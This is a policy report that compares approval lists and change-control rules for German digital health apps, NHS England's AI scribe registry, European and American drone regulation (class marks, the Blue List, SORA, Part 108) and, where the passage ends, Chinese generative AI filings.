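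Legal clearance and a place on a purchaser's list are separate permissions. A purchaser's list, such as the US military's list of drones, affects only what one buyer or group of buyers will pay for, and a product removed from it usually remains legal to sell elsewhere. Purchasers also choose their own standard of evidence, which may be much higher or much lower than the device regulator's.

### How an app enters the German directory

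Germany's digital health applications, known as DiGA, are apps or browser programs that help patients monitor, treat or cope with an illness. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe one, or a patient with the right diagnosis can ask their insurer for one directly. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which ones to list.

Service Bremen's *Apply for inclusion of a digital health application (DiGA)* limits applications to medical devices in risk classes I, IIa and IIb, which excludes the highest class. According to BIOPRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026), the app must already have a CE mark, which shows that it complies with European device law, and BfArM examines whether it meets requirements on safety, quality, data protection and information security. The manufacturer must also prove that the app benefits patients or submit a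 plan for finding out whether it does. BfArM has three months to decide, and the fee is between €1,500 and €6,600, according to the government's FIM-Portal.

The benefit may be medical, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients. An app with proof of benefit gets a permanent listing. Without proof, an app in one of the two lower risk classes can get a provisional listing for a trial period. The manufacturer has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof, and BfArM is supposed to remove the app if the manufacturer doesn't. Apps in class IIb must have proof from the start.

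For reimbursement, the directory is an approved list in the strict sense, because insurers' duty to pay for an app depends on its entry. BfArM still decides on each app individually. Removing an app from the directory ends the duty to pay but does not in itself cancel the CE mark, so the manufacturer may still be able to sell the app to patients who pay for it themselves.

### What happened to the first 74 apps

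GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, has published results for every app listed between 2020 and the end of 2025.

| Route and outcome | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their trial period, about a third failed to show a benefit and were removed from the directory. Of the 34 that succeeded, one in five kept only part of their original scope. Removals are becoming more common, with seven in 2025, the most in any year. Many applicants are never listed. The health ministry (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit) wrote in an October 2025 draft that more than 200 manufacturers had applied since 2020.

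The evidence behind permanent listings is strong by the standards of medical software. According to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) by the industry association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, a recent analysis found that manufacturers had submitted randomised controlled trials for all of them. Such trials are cited for very few AI devices cleared in the United States. The comparison is a little unfair, since most American devices read scans while German apps often provide the treatment themselves. Still, it shows that a purchaser can obtain evidence that a device regulator does not demand.

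The deadlines have been less effective. Almost all the apps removed in 2025 had been on trial for more than 12 months. BfArM let the most expensive app, priced at €2,077.40, stay on trial for 29 months, five more than the legal maximum. The longest case was that of sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, which joined the directory in October 2022. BfArM removed the app after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit, but a court ordered the app back on the list while the manufacturer's challenge continued. The app left the directory in January 2026, after a higher court's decision. By then, insurers had paid the manufacturer's price of €690 for more than three years.

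Delay costs insurers money because manufacturers set their own prices for the first year. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but negotiations cannot begin until the trial is over, so insurers keep paying the original price and claim back the difference later. For the 40 apps with a settled price, the average fell from €552 to €227. Insurers spent about €400 million on all the apps over the whole period, including almost €8 million on the first year of apps that later failed. The law gives them no refund for that year. They are also claiming back more than €25 million in later payments for removed apps and may never recover it all. Nine manufacturers, including the maker of sinCephalea, had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

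GKV-Spitzenverband, whose member insurers pay for the apps, wants to abolish provisional listing. The medical technology association BVMed called its conclusions one-sided, citing requirements it considers partly opaque or very high. Both sides can cite the figures in their favour. Without provisional listing, patients would have waited longer for 34 apps that turned out to help, and some small firms might never have afforded the trials. A lower price from the first day, which GKV-Spitzenverband also proposes, could preserve that advantage and reduce insurers' losses.

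### Changes to a listed app

The manufacturer must notify BfArM of a material change. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), a January ordinance, now defines a change as material if it significantly affects how the app meets the requirements on safety, function and quality, on data protection and security, or on proof of benefit. This includes a change in the group of patients for whom the manufacturer has shown a benefit. Small editorial corrections to the entry need only a simple notice, and the manufacturer must bundle them into no more than four notices a year.

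As with vehicle updates and American medical devices, the manufacturer first decides whether its change passes the test. The fee for a change notice was only €200 in 2025, so it is unlikely to discourage anyone from filing one. A manufacturer may worry more that BfArM will decide an old trial no longer applies to the changed app.

The ordinance also gives BfArM information that does not depend on this judgement. From April 2027, manufacturers of permanently listed apps must report how long and how often patients use them and how many stop using them. From April 2028, they must add patients' own reports of their health and their satisfaction with the app. BfArM checks the figures for plausibility and publishes the main results once an app has data from at least 200 users in a quarter. It must also publish its reasons whenever it removes an app.

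According to GKV-Spitzenverband, both the insurers and the manufacturers' associations objected that this plan would add bureaucracy without providing new information. Their objection is reasonable for the health reports, since answering is voluntary and patients who feel better may be more willing to reply. But a sudden rise in the share of patients who abandon an app would be harder to dismiss.

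### NHS England's registry of AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to check. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, calls these products ambient voice technology. In June 2025 its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned NHS bodies about unregulated scribes. The British Medical Association then advised family doctors to stop using them until they had done data protection and safety checks (Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech*). Price-Forbes later described NHS England's planned supplier registry as a "tactical response" to the use of scribes in the NHS (Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*).

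The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), a notice from February, lists what a supplier had to send:

- a completed assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital products, which cover clinical safety, data protection and cybersecurity
- proof of registration as a class I medical device, with evidence that the supplier monitors safety after sale
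- evidence of benefit in the NHS, which could be a case study or a report
- an account of the model's accuracy, limits and bias, and of how the supplier monitors performance
- a video of up to three minutes for each function
- prices, and a declaration signed by an authorised officer

A procurement team reviews each application within two weeks. It looks for errors and missing documents, and it comments on the videos, but it does not test the product. A supplier that fails can apply again. A listed supplier is responsible for keeping its documents current, and NHS England may carry out further reviews as products develop. The notice contains no grounds or procedure for removing an individual supplier.

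Hospitals therefore still have most of the work to do. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to appoint a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's safety case and hazard log, and write their own. They must assess the effect on patients' privacy, connect the scribe to their record system and train staff to correct its drafts. They should check that it works for people with regional accents or speech disorders and for people who speak English as a second language. Once it is in use, they should audit its notes with data collected independently of the manufacturer. The hospital may also be liable if an error harms a patient.

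### The registry after July 2026

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, announced that many scribes are not medical devices. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) bases the distinction on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. Device law does not cover a scribe that only transcribes or summarises for a clinician to review, but it does cover one that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. Two identical products can therefore have different status. In one of the MHRA's examples, a plain summarising tool becomes a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

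The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a summary already involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. The College fears that more of the responsibility for mistakes will now fall on clinicians and hospitals. But the loss of protection is smaller than it sounds, at least for class I products, because only devices in class IIa and above need certification by an independent body. Even before July, many of the scribes on the registry may never have been independently examined for safety.

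The registry remains open, and NHS England still recommends it. The latest published count is 23 suppliers, from Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (28 April 2026). The entry requirements have become unclear because the July version of NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* no longer lists device registration among the things a supplier must demonstrate, but still requires it in the opening paragraph. A buyer therefore can't assume that a listed scribe is a registered device, or that it needs to be one.

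### How an entry comes to look like proof of safety

NHS England states in its guidance that it does not endorse any listed supplier, but it also calls the registry an "accepted list of suppliers" and advises hospitals to use it to make sure that a product will work with their records. In the registry's launch announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), NHS England urged NHS bodies to use the registry and cited a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters, in which clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. That study tested one product, TORTUS, so it is poor evidence for the other suppliers' tools.

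Suppliers have an interest in overstating what a registry entry means. X-on published a page titled *AVT registry means safer AI in primary care*, and Tandem Health's *Welcoming the AVT Self-Certification Registry* described the evidence that suppliers provide as "verified". Even the Royal College of Physicians referred to the registry as "NHS-approved" while calling for closer oversight.

A small surgery may have nobody who can write a safety case, and the registry is partly meant to save local bodies from duplicating work. A manager who sees a national logo, a signed declaration and a folder of certificates could therefore easily conclude that someone has already tested the product. This does not prove that any hospital has skipped its own checks. German manufacturers benefit from a similar confusion when they advertise provisionally listed apps as clinically proven, which GKV-Spitzenverband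 criticises, although in Germany the trial eventually settles whether the app works.

England's reliance on weaker evidence is partly justified. A scribe drafts a note that a clinician should read, whereas a German app may be a patient's main treatment for depression. Insurers must also pay for apps on the German list, but nobody has to buy a product because it is on the English one. Self-declaration is a reasonable way to collect documents in one place, provided each buyer then examines the product.

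### If the supplier changes the language model

Many AI scribes run on a large language model, which the supplier may replace with a newer one without changing the product's name or appearance. Suppose the suppliers of a German therapy app with a chatbot and an English scribe both switch models on 1 July 2027. The chatbot then responds less patiently to people who repeat themselves, and the scribe more often leaves out symptoms that a patient mentions in passing.

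In Germany, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the new model significantly affected safety, function, data protection or the proof of benefit. It probably should notify BfArM, since the trial tested conversations with the old model, but it might argue that the therapy itself had not changed. If it did not notify BfArM, the first figures covering the new model would be due on 15 April 2028, a review lag of up to nine and a half months. BfArM might then see that more patients were giving up than in the first half of 2027. The health reports would be less useful, because BfArM would have no earlier results to compare them with. A provisionally listed app would not have to send these reports, and changing its model mid-trial would mix results from two versions.

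In England, the scribe's supplier would have to send the registry an updated account of the model's accuracy. The procurement team would only file it, because the published terms have no test for a material change and do not require fresh approval. If the supplier sent nothing, the entry would stay unchanged. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider whether device law applies each time they make a change, but the law would normally still not apply to a new model that only summarised conversations.

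Only the hospital would be able to notice. Its clinicians have to review every draft, but a missing symptom is harder to spot than a wrong one, especially at the end of a busy clinic. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells hospital boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including "at AI model update milestones". A hospital that relied on the registry entry would have no reason to test an update, but one that negotiated advance notice could run the old and new models on the same recorded consultations and compare the notes before the switch.

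## Drones: product lists, declarations and authorised operations

A directory of medical software covers a product, and each hospital then has to judge how well the product works on its own wards. Where a product is used matters even more for drones, because an aircraft that would do little harm in an empty field could kill someone in a crowded market. Governments therefore mostly use marks, declarations and lists to control the drone itself, and require individual authorisation for riskier flights.

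### European class marks

A new consumer drone in the European Union carries a class mark, from C0 for the smallest up to C4. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 sets the requirements for each class. A C0 drone must weigh less than 250 grams, a C2 drone less than 4 kg and a C3 drone less than 25 kg. The mark largely determines where the owner may fly without prior authorisation. A C0 drone may fly over bystanders but not crowds, while a C3 drone must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

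The manufacturer tests the design, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration that the drone meets the requirements. For C0, it may do this alone if it follows the EU's official standards. For C1 to C3, an independent organisation designated by a member state (a notified body) must examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. No authority approves each model. Permission to fly comes from the general rules, and the mark shows which of them apply. Inspectors can test drones on sale and order a recall.

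Manufacturers must take account of changes to software as well as hardware. If a notified body examined the design, the manufacturer must also tell that body about any change that may affect compliance. The manufacturer therefore judges which changes matter, as with car updates under UN Regulation 156.

Updating a drone's firmware, its built-in software, can change its class. In 2022 the Chinese manufacturer DJI obtained a C1 certificate for its Mavic 3, and existing owners could install new firmware and apply for the label. Two drones with the same hardware could therefore fall under different flying rules.

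### American declarations of compliance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts manufacturers' declarations for Remote ID, a radio signal that gives a drone's identity and position during flight, and for flight over people. For flight over people, the FAA divides small drones into four categories by the harm they could do. Drones in Categories 2 and 3 need a declaration. Category 1 drones, which weigh at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams), do not, and Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate instead.

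A Category 2 drone must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. The limit for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), but pilots face tighter restrictions on when they may fly over people. Neither category allows exposed rotors that could cut skin.

The applicant tests the drone by a method that the FAA has accepted and declares the result. If the FAA accepts the declaration, it publishes the declaration online. A pilot may make Category 2 or 3 flights over people only if an accepted declaration covers the drone, so the permission comes from the FAA's acceptance, which the website records. The evidence is still largely the applicant's own declaration, as it is for suppliers on the NHS registry of AI scribes.

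The applicant must also give pilots a list of modifications that leave the drone eligible for its category. If someone makes any other change that affects eligibility, the drone needs a new declaration before it can fly over people again. The list is a little like a pre-agreed change plan, except that the applicant writes it and the FAA does not set pass marks for each future version. The FAA can inspect the applicant's records. It can also withdraw its acceptance of the declaration, which would affect every drone the declaration covers.

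### The Blue List

The US military has published a list of approved drones since 2020, first as Blue UAS ("unmanned aircraft systems") and now usually as the Blue List. Under the Department of Defense's July memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), listed items have authority to operate and any military unit may buy them and fly them on any base, so for military buyers this is an approved list in the strict sense.

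The examination mainly concerns where the parts come from. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that federal law forbids contracts for drones whose flight controllers, radios, cameras or camera mounts come from certain countries, chiefly China. Similar rules cover operating software and data storage. According to *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026), a guide from the trade publication DroneXL, listed drones can still contain Chinese motors and batteries, and a listing does not show that a drone is airworthy.

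*DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026) describes the usual way onto the list. The manufacturer submits a checklist to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which has run the list since December 2025. The manufacturer then hires a "Recognized Assessor", a private firm that checks the drone against the law and files a report. The agency may add the drone based on that report. One manufacturer submitted its documents in September 2025 and was on the list by late July 2026. Its programme manager said that being listed increased sales.

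The assessors have some incentive to be lenient, because the manufacturers choose and pay them. To offset this, the July 2025 memorandum has the agency check a sample of suppliers. It also allows several military bodies to certify products themselves and requires them to respond to submissions within 14 days.

It is less clear how closely anyone checks the software's security before a drone is listed. *DCMA Official Highlights Expedited Blue List Onboarding for Unmanned Systems Vendors* (Bennet, 2026) describes a "cleared" list of complete drones, a "select" tier for drones chosen through competitions or military partners, and a catalogue of components. When the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which then ran the list, announced the two tiers for drones in 2025, it said that a select drone had met both the sourcing and cybersecurity requirements. A cleared drone needed only the sourcing assessment,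 which the armed services could use when deciding whether to let it operate (UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS*). The later memorandum gave every listed item authority to operate, and DroneXL describes cleared drones as having passed a cybersecurity assessment. A buyer concerned about security would do well to ask which checks a particular drone has passed.

The list has grown quickly. DIU (2025) counted more than 39 drones and 165 components in November 2025, and DroneXL puts the number of drones above 50 by early 2026. But products can also be removed for reasons that have little to do with their quality. In one week in March 2025, eight manufacturers left the list and three joined, reducing the total from 15 to 10. According to DroneXL, this happened because the military had moved on to its next selection, not because the hardware was faulty. One of the dropped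 drones, Ascent AeroSystems' Spirit, was back on the list by September.

Such removals affect buyers outside the military, because a growing number of federal and state grants require or favour listed drones. If a model is removed, a police force that trained its pilots on it may be unable to buy more with grant money, although it can still legally fly the ones it has.

### Firmware on the Blue List

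A listing covers one configuration, according to DroneXL. If the owner adds a radio, changes the payload or loads different firmware, the listing does not cover the drone until someone reassesses the change. This rule keeps review from falling behind changes to the drone, but it can also delay urgent improvements for soldiers.

In early 2024, DIU took an average of 45 days to approve a software update and announced a plan to cut this to at most 96 hours (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2024). Military software usually took more than 12 months. In 2025, a DIU director said that automated code-scanning tools allowed DIU to deliver updates in 24 to 96 hours. The July 2025 memorandum sets a target of "within hours", after an automated security check and quick approval by a commander.

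These approval times are impressively short for an approved list, but they depend on checking fewer things. An automated scan can find known security weaknesses, but it is much less likely to reveal that a drone now recognises people less reliably or lands badly in wind. According to the memorandum, units will also collect data every day to retrain their models every night, so even a 24-hour approval would arrive after the next version was ready.

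The memorandum partly avoids this problem by not requiring every drone to be on the list. A colonel or officer of equivalent rank may authorise small drones that comply with the law, provided the drones do not connect to military networks. Soldiers may also build drones from listed components without having the finished aircraft certified. These drones can change faster than any central list can, but the quality of the check depends on the officer and the unit.

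### A list of banned drones

Unlike an approved list, the Covered List names equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) will not authorise. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-produced drones and their critical components. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that dealers may keep selling models the FCC had already authorised, but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. In January 2026 the government also exempted drones on the Blue List, a military purchasing list, until 1 January 2027, so that list now affects which drones civilians can buy.

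The ban also affected software updates, because the FCC treats some software changes as changes to the authorised equipment, and its rules restricted such changes for anything on the Covered List. Without an exception, manufacturers might have been unable to fix faults in drones that people already owned. The law firm Pillsbury describes a January 2026 waiver for software changes that protected consumers from harm and did not degrade the equipment's certified performance. The FCC (2026) justified the waiver by citing the safety and security of drones still in operation.

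In May the FCC (2026) extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029 and widened it to cover another class of software changes.

### Three categories of flight

European law divides drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay in sight and normally remain within 120 metres of the ground. The certified category is for flights comparable in risk to ordinary aviation, such as those carrying passengers, and requires a certified aircraft and operator.

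Most commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight fall in between, in the specific category. The EU has written standard scenarios for a few common operations, in effect assessing them in advance for every operator. An operator whose drone has the right class mark (C5 or C6) can declare that it will follow a scenario, and can start once the national authority confirms that the declaration is complete. For some other operations, the EU's aviation safety agency publishes predefined risk assessments, which shorten the application, but the operator still needs an individual authorisation.

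Operators whose plans fit none of these templates have to carry out their own risk assessment. Nearly all use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation regulators developed.

### SORA as an algorithm

SORA turns a description of a flight into a list of things that the operator must prove. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the method and its tables in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). EASA adopted this version, SORA 2.5, in September 2025 and kept the previous one, SORA 2.0, in force alongside it (EASA (2025)).

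The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million hours in airspace where pilots mainly look out for one another, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. In outline, the operator:

1. describes the flight, including a buffer on the ground where the drone might fall
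2. finds the ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below
3. subtracts points for measures that protect those people
4. finds the air risk class, from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft are extremely rare, to ARC-d, where they are common
5. combines the two classes into an assurance level, known as a SAIL, from I to VI
6. works out how reliably the drone must stay inside its planned area
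7. looks up the safety objectives for that SAIL and gathers the evidence

This table gives the ground risk class for the three smallest sizes of drone. A drone has to meet both limits at the top of a column.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody except participants | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
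| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each tenfold increase in population density above five people per square kilometre adds one point to the risk class. A measure that earns a one-point reduction should therefore cut the risk by about 90%. Such measures include flying when fewer people are outdoors, or fitting a parachute that softens the impact. If the final class is above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

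The final ground class and the air class together determine the SAIL:

| Air risk class | Ground class 2 or less | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The SAIL then determines whether each of 17 safety objectives, such as those for crew training, maintenance, the radio link and aircraft design, requires low, medium or high robustness. Robustness combines how well a measure works with how certain the authority can be that it works. At the low level, the operator usually just declares that it meets the requirement, so even a very good parachute is rated low if only the operator's declaration supports it. At the medium level, the operator normally has to submit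 evidence as well. At the high level, the authority or a body it has designated must verify the claim.

### A delivery flight through the tables

A hypothetical company wants to fly spare parts from a depot to farms. Its drone is 2 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies at a height of 100 metres, beyond the pilot's sight, in uncontrolled airspace over countryside. The most densely populated part of the route has 30 people per square kilometre.

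The drone is too large and too fast for the first column of the ground risk table, so it belongs in the second. Over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, its ground risk class is 4, and the company claims no reductions. Low flights over countryside outside controlled airspace usually fall under ARC-b, which combined with a ground risk class of 4 gives a SAIL of III.

The company must also have a way to avoid crewed aircraft. At this height in ARC-b, that will often be equipment that helps the pilot detect them, together with a plan to descend quickly.

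The next step in SORA is to assess the area the drone could reach if it flew out of control, based on the distance it could cover in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 km. EASA works through an almost identical case, in which buildings mostly protect people in the surrounding area. The drone there needs only the lowest level of containment, as long as the area averages no more than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of over 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flight. The company would therefore need a procedure to check for large festivals nearby.

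At SAIL III, one of the 17 objectives requires no proof, six require low robustness, nine medium and one high. The high one concerns operating procedures, and the six low ones all relate to the drone's design, its manufacturer or its radio link. The company therefore has to prove a good deal about its own organisation, but the authority may accept a statement about the aircraft from the drone's designer.

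### The same drone over more people

The next table changes only the population density. It keeps the air risk at ARC-b and again assumes no reductions.

| People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL | Objectives at low, medium and high robustness | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 3 | II | 10, 1, 0 | Designer's statement |
| Under 50 | 4 | III | 6, 9, 1 | Designer's statement |
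| Under 500 | 5 | IV | 0, 13, 4 | Verification report from EASA |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V | 0, 2, 15 | Type certificate from EASA |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | 0, 0, 17 | Type certificate from EASA |

If the company gains a customer in a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the SAIL rises from III to V, even though the drone has not changed. Fifteen objectives then need outside verification, and the drone needs a type certificate, a formal approval of an aircraft design. A small delivery company could hardly obtain one by itself, so it would depend on the manufacturer.

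The company might instead reduce the risk. If the drone is too light to break through a roof and most people below are indoors, the company can subtract one point from the ground risk class for shelter. It can subtract another for a parachute of medium robustness, which brings the class back from 6 to 4. Under SORA, the air risk differs between towns and countryside, and low flights over a built-up area usually start at ARC-c. This makes the SAIL IV, rather than the III it would be if the air risk were still ARC-b. At SAIL IV, the company avoids the type certificate but still needs a report from EASA.

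Changing the route could be cheaper. The company has to use the highest population density anywhere under the flight or its buffer, so one short stretch over houses can determine what evidence it needs for the whole journey. A detour along a river might avoid the houses.

The boundaries between classes are a weakness of the method. A drone over 490 people per square kilometre needs only SAIL IV, while one over 510 needs SAIL V, although the risk is almost the same. The population figures are also less exact than the boundaries suggest. EASA notes that maps based on census data may show shopping or industrial areas as empty when they are full of people during the day. National authorities can require corrections, and operators can offer better data.

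SORA also does not cover privacy, security or damage to infrastructure, and its current version does not assess collisions between two drones. For several drones flying together, EASA recommends examining failures that could affect them all at once. For example, a faulty software update could cause the same failure in every drone that shares the software.

### Changes after authorisation

The company's application ends in a portfolio that links every claim to its evidence. EASA describes this portfolio as a safety case. The national authority assesses it and issues an authorisation for the operation, with limits and conditions. The authorisation can cover several named locations, or any suitable location if the operator has a reliable way of choosing them. The operator's permission comes from this authorisation, and no published list adds to it.

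Under Regulation (EU) 2019/947, an operator must apply for an updated authorisation if it significantly changes the operation or the safety measures listed in its authorisation. A firmware update that changed when a drone's parachute opens would probably require an application. If an update changed only how the drone recognises obstacles, the need to apply would depend on whether the authorisation relied on that function. Authorities may also set their own procedures for changes to the portfolio.

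Rules for the aircraft itself become stricter as the SAIL rises. At SAIL III, where the authority can accept the designer's statement, a new version of the software might fly without anyone outside the company and the designer examining it. At SAIL V, the drone has a type certificate, and European aviation law requires EASA, or a design organisation it has approved, to approve changes to the certified design. The same update to the same drone could therefore go straight onto aircraft flying over farms but need approval before it flew over a suburb. Unlike the class marks and the Blue List, this rule puts the most scrutiny where a fault could hurt the most people.

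### Operators that approve their own flights

Because separate applications may be impractical for a company that flies many different routes, the EU offers a light UAS operator certificate, which can let the company authorise its own flights in the specific category. To obtain one, the company must have a safety management system, a named manager accountable for it, and a manual that describes how the company assesses and controls risk. The national authority examines the company and states in the certificate which kinds of operation the company may approve.

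The certificate holder still has to assess each operation and keep the records, but it does not have to wait for the authority's decision. In the farm delivery example, it could work through the SORA tables for a new village and begin flights as soon as its own staff approved the assessment. The certificate does not remove the design requirements, so a flight at SAIL IV would still need a drone with a report from EASA.

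The certificate has no fixed end date, but the authority can limit, suspend or revoke it. The holder must get approval before changing the certificate's terms or significantly changing its safety management system. The authority therefore controls the method but may learn about a particular flight only from an inspection or an accident.

This resembles an FDA change plan for medical software, except that the certificate can cover operations that nobody had planned when the authority granted it. The company therefore has more freedom, but much more depends on its judgement, and the people who assess a flight have the same employer as the people who want it to go ahead.

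### American waivers

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). It normally requires the crew to keep the drone in sight. The FAA can waive this and several other rules for a named applicant if it finds that the applicant can fly safely under the waiver's conditions.

The applicant describes the aircraft, place, crew and hazards, and explains how it will control the risk. The FAA publishes guidance on what to include, but Part 107 has no equivalent of the SORA tables, so an applicant is less able to predict how much evidence will be enough. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days. A waiver can set detailed conditions, such as a maximum height or observers along the route.

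Carrying other people's goods for payment is one of the most common reasons to fly a drone beyond the crew's view, but the FAA cannot use these waivers to allow it. Delivery companies have therefore had to get certified as air carriers and obtain exemptions from rules that Congress and the FAA wrote with crewed aircraft in mind.

### The delayed Part 108 rule

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case authorisation with general rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the change to help emergency services, infrastructure inspection and deliveries if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

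The proposal divides approval between the aircraft, the operator and the area:

- **Aircraft.** The manufacturer would declare that the design meets standards accepted by the FAA, and would not need a type certificate. The FAA would review the declaration before accepting it.
- **Operator.** A company with a smaller or less risky operation would need a permit. For package delivery, a permit would cover at most 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. Larger operations would need a certificate, for which the FAA would examine the company more closely and require a safety management system.
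- **Area.** The operator would ask the FAA to approve the boundaries of the area and the expected number of daily flights. The limits would depend partly on population density, which the proposal divides into five categories.

A companion rule, Part 146, would cover firms that provide services to drone operators, such as software that keeps their flights apart.

The division would let one aircraft declaration support many operators, and a company could expand into a new area without anyone examining the drone again. SORA links the aircraft and the operation more closely, since a move to a more densely populated area can change the evidence required for the aircraft. The American arrangement should be quicker for companies that use a common model. But an accepted declaration would have to provide enough assurance for every area where the rules allowed that model to fly, and whether it did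 would depend heavily on how the FAA treated software changes after acceptance.

Part 108 was still not in force in early December 2026. Congress had told the FAA to propose a rule by September 2024 and to finish it within 16 months of the proposal, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months late, on 7 August 2025, which made 7 December 2026 the deadline for the final rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed that date too. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the text since 10 July.

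One of the main disputes is over which aircraft should give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing rules, which account for how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect and avoid all aircraft. The FAA reopened the question for comments in January 2026. A later report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

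The pilots' objection is reasonable, because a pilot in an old aeroplane may not see a small drone in time to avoid it. Equipment that can detect every aircraft would solve this problem but add cost and weight to each drone. SORA handles the same risk flight by flight, through its air risk classes, whereas a general American rule has to settle it for the whole country.

Companies still depend on individual waivers and exemptions. The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, asked the government on 7 December to publish both rules and wants the final text to explain how companies that already hold waivers can move to the new system.

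## Registries of AI models in China and the European Union

A general-purpose AI model is harder to assess before release than a delivery drone because it can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, answering a medical question or looking for weaknesses in a computer network, and its developer may not yet know how well it does each. China publishes the names of AI services that have passed a review before launch. The European Union has also provided for a public list, which is supposed to name the models whose developers have extra safety duties, but a model doesn't have to be on the list to be released.

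### Filing a service in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, so a model used only by a company's own staff is exempt. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers must file if their services have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes". That test covers almost any public chatbot.

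The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in practice treats a filing as an application rather than a simple notice. The provider sends the regulator's provincial office a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial staff review the documents and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the national administration, which does its own review and issues a filing number. The provider may launch the service only after receiving this individual approval, which the published list records.

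A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers the app with the local regulator and skips the national review. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the official totals to the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert records the regulator's later notices.

| Period | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
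|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total | 868 | 530 |

The true figure is now higher, since the regulator announced seven more filings in July for services that run on phones. The provincial offices handle unequal shares of the work. Beijing had about 30% of the filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

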